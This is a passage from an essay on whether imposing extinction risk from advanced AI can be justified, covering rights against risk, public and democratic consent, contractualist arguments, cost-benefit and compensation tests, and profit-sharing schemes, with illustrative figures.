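This is less of a problem for the argument about AI than it seems. Someone can be unsure whether a one-in-a-million risk violates my rights and still be sure that a stranger playing Russian roulette with my head does. It is harder to say whether building advanced AI is more like driving or more like Russian roulette, because experts' estimates of the risk are so far apart.

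A research project at Stockholm University proposes that the strength of a person's right against a risk should depend on their attitude to risk. This could work when we can expose different people to different risks. But everyone faces the same risk of extinction, so the strongest right would limit that risk for everyone, and the most cautious person would again have something close to a veto.

Another response is to abandon rights and minimise expected deaths. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a factory. The manager can either send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1% risk each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if he doesn't. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to sacrifice one person in this way.

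### A fair system of risks

Hansson looks for a compromise between these two extremes. He starts with a presumption that nobody may expose another person to a risk, then tries five rules for when we can override it.

| When a risk is acceptable | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Its total benefits outweigh it | Some people can gain at other people's expense |
| The person exposed to it gains more than they risk | It would ban most driving, because strangers' journeys don't help me |
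| As above, or several people share the same risk and each gains from the arrangement | People can't exchange different risks, such as pollution from two factories that make different products |
| It belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage | A protected upper class could leave all the dangerous work to a lower class that gains very little |
| It belongs to such a system, and the system is equitable | Hansson proposes this rule, but says it needs more detail |

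Driving fits the last rule fairly well, because drivers endanger each other and in return can all get around. AI fits it less well, because a few companies endanger billions of people who pose no comparable risk to them.

It is also unclear whether AI works to everyone's advantage. In an earlier example, a worker expected AI to raise her consumption by 10%, which gave her a break-even risk of 1.6%. If the actual risk is 1%, she gains from the gamble, but someone who would lose income even if the AI were perfectly safe does not.

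Even the worker may not be getting a fair share. The founder in the same example faced the same chance of death but expected a hundredfold gain. Their situation resembles the class society that led Hansson to add his last requirement. Dividing the gains more fairly, perhaps through payments, could remove this objection.

To give people any real protection, we would have to judge each large new risk by whether taking it improves the technological system that already exists. A defender of AI could reply that AI should be judged as part of technological progress as a whole, which has benefited almost everyone. A translator may lose her job to AI, but she also has electricity and antibiotics. That reasoning would justify too much risk. If technology as a whole has made her life twice as good, she could face a 50% risk of extinction and still be no worse off than if she had no technology at all.

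### Actual, implied and hypothetical consent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that a patient, though not an expert, can veto a treatment that every doctor recommends. This is practical because the treatment mainly affects the patient.

Informed consent is hard to extend to technologies that affect millions of people, as Hansson (2006) argued in *Informed Consent Out of Context*. Giving everyone a veto would bring back the stalemate, but without one people can't opt out, so Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call the arrangement informed consent. The third premise is therefore true if consent means permission from each individual, but few dams or power stations have had such permission either.

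Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* compares kinds of consent for another technology that could affect everyone. The most demanding is explicit consent, where people actually agree. They must understand what they are agreeing to, and nobody may coerce or manipulate them. Wong thinks it is practically impossible to get this from everyone. He also asks how people could be properly informed when scientists are deeply uncertain, or choose freely when they can't opt out.

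Using AI products does not imply consent to catastrophic risk, although some people infer the public's consent from its use of AI. Refusing to use a chatbot doesn't lower a person's risk of extinction, so using one shows only that the product is worth its price to the user. Someone who is happy with a translation tool hasn't agreed to let a company build superintelligence. Many users also know little about the dangers, and some use AI mainly because they fear falling behind at work.

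We might instead infer consent from the risks that people accept from other technologies. Wong objects that this assumes that we can compare the risks objectively and that people's choices in one area of life apply in another. A miner may accept a dangerous job for higher pay, but that doesn't permit a stranger to expose him to the same danger. Inferring consent this way would also give a lot of power to the experts who decide which risks are comparable.

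Finally, we can ask what people would agree to under ideal conditions, for example if they were rational and impartial. Wong notes that this hypothetical consent is the easiest to use, but it isn't clear why it should bind anyone, since nobody has agreed to anything. If a decision is legitimate because the conditions are fair, we can appeal to their fairness without mentioning consent. Hansson adds that people under these conditions might follow different rules for dealing with risk. Harsanyi expected them to maximise expected utility, while Rawls expected them to protect themselves against the worst outcome, and these rules can lead to opposite decisions about AI.

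### Democratic consent and the superintelligence statement

Häggström rejects an individual veto but thinks AI companies need collective consent through democratic decisions. Even successful AI is likely to disrupt the labour market and transform society, so he considers it unjust to proceed without asking the public. He wants AI risk to be a central election issue and voters to be well informed about it, but wrote in August 2025 that neither was the case.

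According to Wong, the kind of consent people demand depends on their view of democracy. Those who want citizens to take part directly in decisions tend to ask for explicit consent, while those who prefer to leave them to elected representatives may be satisfied if people would accept the institutions that choose the representatives. Wong also describes a proposal by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer that geoengineering would be legitimate if the institutions deciding on it represented everyone affected and respected their moral rights. By that standard, an American election can't authorise an AI that endangers people in India, because those people aren't represented in it.

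A vote also doesn't mean the losing side has consented. If two passengers in Häggström's taxi vote to jump the bridge, the driver still doesn't have the third passenger's permission. Democracies protect some individual rights from majorities for this reason. But if everyone has to face the same risk and nobody can have a veto, an equal vote may be the fairest procedure available, and it is at least fairer than leaving the decision to a few executives.

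The demand for public consent became the subject of a large campaign on October 22, 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released a statement on superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* accuses technology companies of proceeding without "broad public consent".

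Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* says the signatories include five Nobel laureates and are the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute later listed 134,015 signatures.

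Companies can normally release a technology unless somebody stops them, but under the statement they would need public support before they began. The statement also asks for scientific consensus, which makes it harder to win that support by misleading people about the danger.

But the statement doesn't define "strong public buy-in". It could mean a bare majority or three quarters of voters, in one country or worldwide. A majority of Americans is only about 2% of humanity. It also doesn't specify an acceptable probability of catastrophe, so someone who would accept a 1% risk and someone who would accept none could both sign it.

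The public does seem to support some kind of condition. A comment below plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum post about the letter, quotes a poll in which 64% of people wanted some form of proof before anyone developed superhuman AI, and only 5% supported the current path of fast, unregulated development. Such a poll shows what people want, but it can't replace their consent, because answering a poll doesn't authorise anyone to act.

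### Consent to one launch and to the next

People might accept one gamble without agreeing to a whole series, which is why Häggström objects to applying a 2% risk limit separately to each new model. He warns that humanity would probably be extinct after a few dozen releases.

We can check this with simple arithmetic. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n releases is

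1 − 0.98^n

If each release carries a 2% risk, the total risk is 18% after 10 releases and about 51% after 35. To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2%, each release would have to carry a risk below 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,700.

The risks may not be independent. If the main uncertainty is whether current safety methods work at all, each successful release is some evidence that they do, and the total risk will be lower than 51%. However, a weak model's good behaviour may be little evidence of how a much more capable one will behave.

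The forum post *On extinction risk over time and AI* argues that we should never accept an extinction risk, because such risks accumulate. Anyone who accepts one now will find reasons to accept another later, until one of them kills us. The post allows exceptions if AI would lower the overall risk of extinction, or if the alternative would be even worse than extinction.

This argument assumes that the risks won't shrink fast enough to keep the total low. If the first release has a 2% risk and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the total will never reach 4%, however many releases there are. A commenter on the post also notes that a successful release might end the series, because a safe superintelligence could protect humanity from later dangers. But nobody can promise either outcome. A public that wanted to limit its exposure would need to cap the total risk from all companies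 and count past releases against that cap.

### Justifying the risk to each person

Some philosophers think a risk can be acceptable without anyone's actual consent, as long as we can justify it to each person. Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is right only if it follows from principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that people can object only on their own behalf. We compare their complaints one by one and never add them up, so saving one person's life takes priority over curing any number of headaches.

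Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risks. Rüger discusses an example by the philosopher Johann Frick, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine will save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of what happens to the other children.

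Frick defends ex ante contractualism, which considers each child's prospects beforehand. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 and death is worth 0, the riskier vaccine is worth 9.99 to every child. Frick would choose it because we could tell each child that we did what was best for them. Ex post contractualists look at outcomes instead. They would choose the safer vaccine because about 1,000 children will die from the virus if we choose the riskier one, and each will have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Scanlon took this approach at first but later changed his mind, crediting Frick.

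Rüger objects to Frick's view with a story about a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. You can let him shoot the one weak box, killing the person inside, or the other 25, slightly injuring each occupant and reducing their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you know who is in the weak box, both kinds of contractualist will save that person. But if nobody knows, each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.62 if the villain shoots the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots the others. On Frick's theory, you should then let the person in the weak box die. Rüger thinks it shouldn't matter whether we know who the victim would be, and that the theory in effect allows many small injuries to outweigh a death.

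Extinction removes much of this disagreement. If a million people each face an independent 0.1% risk of death, somebody will almost certainly die. But if one event will kill either everyone or no one, the chance that somebody dies is the same as the chance that any particular person dies. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022) describes an ex post approach that discounts complaints by how unlikely they are to arise. Without some discount, the smallest chance of a plane crash could be enough to prohibit flying. Under this approach, a 0.1% extinction risk produces a complaint one-thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death, just as it does ex ante.

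Discounted ex post contractualism therefore gives oddly little weight to extinction risk. It treats a 0.1% risk of death to each of a million people as much more serious if the deaths are independent than if either everyone dies or no one does. Anyone who considers extinction worse than scattered deaths will find this hard to accept.

Contractualism may also permit more extinction risk than utilitarianism does. Consider again the five people whose limits ranged from 0.1% to 40%, and assume that all their present lives are equally valuable. At a risk of 3%, the surgeon loses about 3% of the value of her life if the AI goes ahead, while the patient loses the chance of a 62% gain if it doesn't. The patient's complaint remains the strongest until the risk reaches about 25%. A planner who added up utilities would stop at 13.9%, because the other three people's losses would count too. (The figure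 of 25% is illustrative, like the original example.)

Some contractualists would avoid this result by giving more weight to harms we impose than to benefits we withhold. If an imposed loss counted ten times as much as a missed gain, the limit would fall from 25% to 5.8%. But contractualism itself doesn't determine how large this weight should be.

Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that contractualism fails for ordinary risks because many of its principles are a disguised form of aggregation and the others would prohibit all action if applied to everyday conduct. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes a compromise that counts both the harms that happen and the risks people live under. On this view, people could have a complaint about living with the risk of extinction even if the catastrophe never came.

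### People who would die without AI

Banning AI would also affect people who haven't agreed to a ban, including some whose lives AI might have saved. The patient in our example could reasonably say that nobody asked for his consent. If every policy that lacks everyone's consent is wrong, then launching the AI and banning it are both wrong, and we can't use the argument to choose between them.

One reply is that in an AI catastrophe the surgeon would kill the patient, whereas otherwise the disease would. Most people consider killing worse than failing to save. But a ban does more than fail to save the patient, because it stops others from helping him. A government that stops a doctor from treating a willing patient is more to blame than a stranger who does nothing.

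Yet we may stop a rescuer who endangers others. The police can stop an ambulance driver from driving through a crowd to save time, even if the patient will die as a result. The patient has a claim to help, but not regardless of the harm to strangers. This seems right to me as a description of ordinary morality, but it doesn't rule out every risk. We let ambulances speed because the danger is small and any of us might need one, which is very close to Hansson's idea of a fair system.

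A ban on superintelligence also needn't stop narrower AI from finding new treatments. The more narrower systems can do, the fewer deaths the ban will cause.

Another way to compare the options is to count lives. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. Even if AI would prevent all these deaths from its first day, a one-year delay would save lives on balance if it reduced the extinction risk by more than 0.8 percentage points. New treatments would take time to reach people, so a smaller reduction would be enough. This calculation can justify a delay to a planner who wants to save the most lives, but not to a patient who will die during it.

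### People not yet born

Future people can't consent to anything we do today. Wong points out that no technology with long-term effects could therefore meet a requirement of explicit consent. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, goes further, arguing that appeals to the consent of future generations are confused and give us no reason to restrict genetic engineering of embryos.

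Someone who never exists also can't complain about extinction. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) cites the contractualist Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction wouldn't be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on people alive at the time, for example if everyone freely decided not to have children. Torres uses the term "equivalence view" for the idea that extinction is only as bad as the suffering and early deaths it causes. People who hold "further-loss views" think the absence of future generations is an additional loss.

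Both groups would condemn an AI that killed 8 billion people against their will. But those who also want to count the loss of future generations can't do so by appealing to consent.

Even people who will certainly exist may have only weak claims against a small risk. Curran imagines a philanthropist who can save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of death for 100 million people, saving 50 lives on average. But it would improve each person's chance of survival by only 1 in 2 million, while each patient would almost certainly be saved. If we compare people's claims one at a time, the patients come first. Curran argues that most efforts to protect the distant future face the same problem, because they make so little difference to any one person's prospects.

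Future people could have much stronger complaints if humanity survived but permanently lost control to AI. They would have to live with a decision made before they were born, like children who grow up beside a leaking waste dump. These particular people might not have existed without that decision, but this wouldn't make their lives any better, and it would be a poor excuse for leaving them no way to change their situation.

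## Whether the gainers could compensate everyone else

Someone who objects to a risk because they expect to lose by it might accept it for enough money. This idea underlies the Kaldor–Hicks test, or compensation test, which a policy passes if the gainers could pay the losers enough to accept it and still be better off. According to Broome's *How to value a person's life* (2022), the economist Nicholas Kaldor recommended the test in 1939 with John Hicks's support, and it became the basis of traditional cost-benefit analysis.

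A policy passes this test if the gainers could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Suppose an AI would make an investor $1 million richer and cost a translator $300,000 in lost income. The AI passes because the investor could pay the translator $400,000 and both would come out ahead. But nobody has to make the payment, and without it the translator is $300,000 poorer. If the investor does pay, nobody loses, and the policy satisfies the much less controversial principle that a change is good if it helps some people and harms no one. In an earlier paper, *Trying to Value a Life*, Broome (1978) considered the test valid only when the compensation is paid.

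The unpaid version also has technical problems. Broome cites Tibor Scitovsky's 1941 finding that a change and its reversal can both pass the usual calculation, which would make each situation better than the other. In 1974, Robin Boadway showed that gainers sometimes can't compensate losers even when their measured gains exceed the losses, because large payments change market prices.

### The price of a 1% risk

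Jones uses a value of $10 million per life. At that value, a 1% extinction risk costs each American $100,000, or $34 trillion for 340 million people. US output is about $29 trillion a year, based on his figure of $85,000 per person.

However, the $34 trillion covers the rest of people's lives, so we should compare it with AI's benefits over the same period. Spread over 40 years, it is $850 billion a year, or about 3% of output. In the optimistic forecast by Cerutti and colleagues, AI raises US output by 5.4% after ten years, or about $1.6 trillion a year. If output rises steadily to that level and then stays there, the gains over 40 years total about $55 trillion, ignoring discounting. On these illustrative numbers, the AI would pass the test at a 1% risk but fail at any risk above 1.6%.

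This limit is higher than the 0.87% given earlier for the same forecast, because the earlier calculation applied the 5.4% to $40,000 of consumption instead of $85,000 of output. Households don't consume everything the economy produces, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to what they would accept.

The value of a statistical life is also uncertain. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US Department of Transportation used a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million for 2021. A 1% risk would then cost Americans between $24 trillion and $56 trillion, and at the top of that range the AI would narrowly fail the compensation test. These figures exclude the other 7.7 billion people who would face the same risk.

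### Why money stops working for large risks

Government agencies estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce a small risk, or by looking at how much extra workers earn in dangerous jobs. We can't simply scale these estimates up to large risks, because as the risk grows, people are less likely to live to spend their compensation, and each additional dollar adds less to their utility.

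The table shows the yearly payments for someone with average American consumption, a risk aversion (γ) of 2 and a v of 6. The second column assumes the price rises in proportion to the risk. The third gives the smallest payment that would compensate the person for the risk, and the fourth gives the most the person would pay to avoid it. The figures are illustrative and based on Jones's utility function.

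| Risk of death | Proportional price | Least they would accept | Most they would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $240 | $242 | $239 |
| 1% | $2,400 | $2,580 | $2,260 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $18,500 | $9,230 |
| 10% | $24,000 | $80,000 | $15,000 |
| 14% | $33,600 | $1.7 million | $18,300 |
| 15% | $36,000 | No sum is enough | $18,900 |

The proportional price works well for risks up to about 1%, but at 10% it is less than a third of what the person needs. Above 1 − 6/7, or about 14.3%, no payment is enough, because of the ceiling on utility described earlier. Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives . . . ?*, likewise thought that there is probably some risk short of certain death for which money can't compensate a person.

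The ceiling is lower for richer people. Someone who consumes $200,000 a year already has a utility of 6.8, so no payment could compensate them for a risk above 2.9%. With log utility there is no ceiling, but an average American would still need about $16 million a year to accept a 50% risk.

The ceiling applies only to money, so wealthy AI companies can't pay people enough to make up for a sufficiently high extinction risk. An AI that cured diseases might still compensate them with extra years of life, which is why Jones's planner accepts a risk of up to 29% when AI halves mortality.

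### Who has to pay whom

The last two columns of the table measure different things. Willingness to accept is the smallest payment a person would take to bear a risk, and willingness to pay is the largest payment they would make to avoid it. Willingness to pay is limited by what a person has, but willingness to accept isn't. Linnerooth describes the two measures as having different starting points, one being the person's welfare before the change and the other their welfare after it.

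Choosing between the measures means deciding who holds the right. If people have a right to be free of the risk, the developer must pay them to accept it, but if the developer has a right to launch, people must pay it not to.

Suppose an AI with a 5% extinction risk would earn its owners $12,000 a year for each person it endangers, and nobody else would gain anything. If the people at risk have the right to block the launch, the owners can't afford to compensate them, because each person would need $18,500 to accept the risk. If the owners have the right to launch, the people at risk can't afford to pay them not to, because each would pay at most $9,230. Whoever has the right at the start keeps it, even though the AI, the risk and people's preferences are the same in both cases.

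At a 1% risk, the two measures differ by only about 14%, so the choice between them rarely matters for small risks. But a company already building a dangerous AI has an interest in treating the danger as part of the status quo and asking what the public would pay to remove it. Anyone who thinks people have a right not to be endangered without their consent should instead ask how much compensation the public would accept for bearing the danger.

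### Broome's objection

Many ordinary projects will almost certainly kill somebody. A government planning a large dam may expect one construction worker to die without knowing which one. Economists usually handle this by asking what each worker would accept for a slightly higher risk of death. Broome argued in 1978 that this is a mistake:

1. The compensation test measures a loss by the smallest payment that would make up for it.
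2. No payment makes up for death, because the dead can't spend money. (Broome leaves aside money that people would like to leave to their heirs.)
3. If the government knows that somebody will die, it knows that no payment will make up for that person's loss, whoever it turns out to be.
4. People accept small payments only because they don't know who will die. A government that treats these payments as the full cost of the project takes unfair advantage of their ignorance.

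Broome imagines a project that will kill people whose names a computer has put in a sealed box. The project may pass the compensation test while the box stays shut, but it would fail if somebody opened the box, because the people named would refuse any sum. The same people die in both cases. The usual method can also favour a project that kills a thousand unknown people over one that kills a single known person. And if people ignore a risk of 1 in 10 million, a project that killed five people at random in a country of 50 million would be counted as having no cost.

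Broome thinks a project that passes the compensation test should go ahead, provided that the gainers pay, but failing the test doesn't show that a project should be rejected. He doesn't conclude that life is infinitely valuable or that every project that causes a death is wrong. He compares measuring losses in money to measuring them in roses. No number of roses could make up for a major loss, so many good projects would fail a test that used them. Money is a better measure, but it still can't measure the loss of a life.

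Linnerooth agrees with Broome about large risks but defends the usual method for small ones, where the payment people require closely tracks their loss of utility. Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, explain why learning the victims' identities changes the result. In their example, two people care only about money they live to spend. Suppose each has $100,000 and would certainly survive without the project, which gives each of them $12,000 but exposes them to an average risk of 10%. (The amounts are illustrative.)

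If both know only the average risk, each needs $11,111 to accept it, so the project passes. Now suppose they learn that one of them faces a 20% risk and the other faces none. The first needs $25,000, which is more than the $24,000 they receive between them, so the project fails. Yet their total expected utility is the same in both cases, and higher than without the project. The test's result changes because a dollar is worth less to someone less likely to be alive to spend it. Hammitt and Treich conclude that adding up compensation is not the same as adding up utility, unless we adjust for what money is worth to each person.

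Broome wrote something similar in 2022. He still wants to abolish traditional cost-benefit analysis, but he accepts that people's willingness to pay, adjusted in this way, provides useful information about the value of their lives. The two sides are therefore closer than they appear. The value of a statistical life may be a reasonable estimate of how bad a death is when the risk is small and nobody knows who will die. It doesn't show that anyone has compensated for the death, and a government that approves the dam can't truthfully claim that nobody will lose.

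### Extinction and the sealed box

Extinction has no anonymous victims, since we could in principle list everyone who would die. This undermines the third step of Broome's objection. The government building the dam knows that it will leave somebody without adequate compensation, but an AI with a 1% extinction risk has a 99% chance of killing nobody, in which case everyone keeps both their life and the payment. Broome's argument would apply in full only if each American faced a separate 1% risk, since about 3.4 million of them would then die.

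The sealed box is still a problem. Suppose it contains a note that reads either "everyone" or "nobody". People might accept $2,580 a year while they think there is a 1% chance that it reads "everyone", but they would refuse any sum if they knew that it did. Broome lists further research as one way to open such a box. A company that launches an AI before doing research that could show whether it is safe keeps the box shut and benefits from the lower price people accept while they don't know.

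The objection is strongest when the company knows more than the public. In one of Broome's cases, the government knows who the victims will be but hasn't told them, so it can still compensate them cheaply. If a company's private tests suggest a 5% risk of extinction but it pays people for a 1% risk, they get only a seventh of the compensation they need, based on the figures in the table. Even if people are happy with the amount, a payment can't be fair compensation unless they have the best available estimate of the risk.

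### Why risks to the poor look cheap

Poor people need less money than rich people to accept the same risk. With log utility, someone who consumes $40,000 a year would accept a 1% risk for about $2,500 a year, while someone who consumes $4,000 would accept it for about $150. Broome points out that this is because money is worth more to the poor, not because their lives are worth less.

Suppose an AI has a 1% extinction risk and would raise one person's consumption of $40,000 by 10%. Nine other people, who consume $4,000 each, would gain nothing. After allowing for the risk, the first person is better off by the equivalent of $1,500 a year. The other nine would need about $1,370 between them as compensation for the risk, so the AI passes the test. Nobody is worse off if the first person pays them, but without payment each of the nine loses slightly more utility than the first person gains.

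Valuing everyone's life equally reverses the result. If each poor person's loss counts as $2,500, the nine losses total $22,500 and the AI fails by a wide margin. Weighting the money by log utility also reverses the result. A dollar is then worth about ten times as much to someone who consumes a tenth as much, so a single poor person's loss counts as about $1,520, slightly more than the rich person's gain.

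Equal values make less sense if people will receive the money. Someone who consumes $4,000 might gladly accept $500 a year for the risk, and a rule that required $2,500 could prevent a deal that both sides want. A government should therefore use people's own prices to set payments they will receive, and use equal values or weights when no one will be paid.

### The case for keeping cost-benefit analysis

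Shulman and Thornley use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much governments should spend on preventing catastrophes. They expect a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Even if all the benefits came at the end of the decade and the government discounted them by 7% a year, they would be worth $646 billion. About 80% of this would go to Americans already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test without counting future generations. With less cautious assumptions, the benefits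 are more than 20 times the cost.

The weakest number is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds that fit our present evidence and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. The claim is plausible, but nobody can test it. AI spending alone requires a much smaller effect, because Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. At the same cautious rates, that spending would pay for itself if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

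Jones similarly asks how much is worth spending to reduce the risk from AI. He assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, which unlimited spending could cut by half and spending one year's GDP would cut by a quarter. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1%, though in a third of them it is zero because the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it. For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

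Shulman and Thornley also argue on democratic grounds for basing policy on what citizens would pay for their own safety. Such a policy won't cost citizens much more than it is worth to them, while one that gave overwhelming weight to future generations might require enormous sacrifices and lose public support. Shulman and Thornley would still let people pay for moral aims. For example, if Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year to humanity's long-term survival, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges that might help survivors rebuild after a catastrophe.

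In his Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Andrew Leigh acknowledges that expected values are hard to calculate when nobody knows the probabilities. But he thinks abandoning cost-benefit analysis would deprive us of a disciplined way to consider how much we could lose.

This is a good defence of using the method to reduce risk, because the people who pay for the measures also get the protection, and a 0.1-point reduction is small enough for the value of a statistical life to be a reasonable guide. The calculation doesn't show that a company may create the risk. People who accept too little compensation for an extinction risk may lose their lives, which is a much worse loss than the money taxpayers lose by buying more safety than they wanted.

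### Sharing AI profits in advance

Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises in advance to share any extremely large profits it makes. Under a public equity fund, a government holds shares in AI companies and passes the income on to citizens. Either could compensate people for bearing the risk of catastrophe.

A company's windfall clause pays people only if the AI succeeds and they live long enough to collect. The promise can still be valuable, because someone can sensibly accept a gamble for a prize they will receive only if they survive. But they would have to trust the company to keep its promise after it had become extraordinarily rich and powerful. Shares given out before the launch require less trust, because people can sell them before the danger begins.

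Compensating everyone would take an enormous amount of money. Suppose a fund gave Americans a 10% stake in a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when it listed its shares. Each person would get about $440, which would compensate them for about a 1 in 23,000 risk of death if a life is valued at $10 million. Compensating them for a 1% risk would take the entire value of 23 such companies. People would need less cash if AI also raised their wages or improved their health, but a small public stake can't come close to compensating them for the risks that many AI leaders have mentioned.

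Deciding who gets what would also be difficult. With γ = 2, the cleaner in the earlier example, who consumes $20,000 a year, would need about $520 a year to accept a 1% risk if she gained nothing else from AI. The surgeon, who consumes $200,000, would need about $105,000, and at a 3% risk no sum would be enough. Full compensation would therefore mean paying the surgeon about 200 times as much as the cleaner, which few people would consider fair. It would also encourage everyone to exaggerate their caution. Equal payments are simpler and fairer, but they would leave many rich or cautious people worse off than without the AI.

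Governments could instead use the money to reduce the risk. Jones raises the possibility of taxing the chips AI companies use and spending the revenue on safety research. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $1,210 per American and, on their cautious assumptions, provide protection worth about $1,960. If they are right about its effect, the package would benefit Americans more than $1,210 each in cash would.
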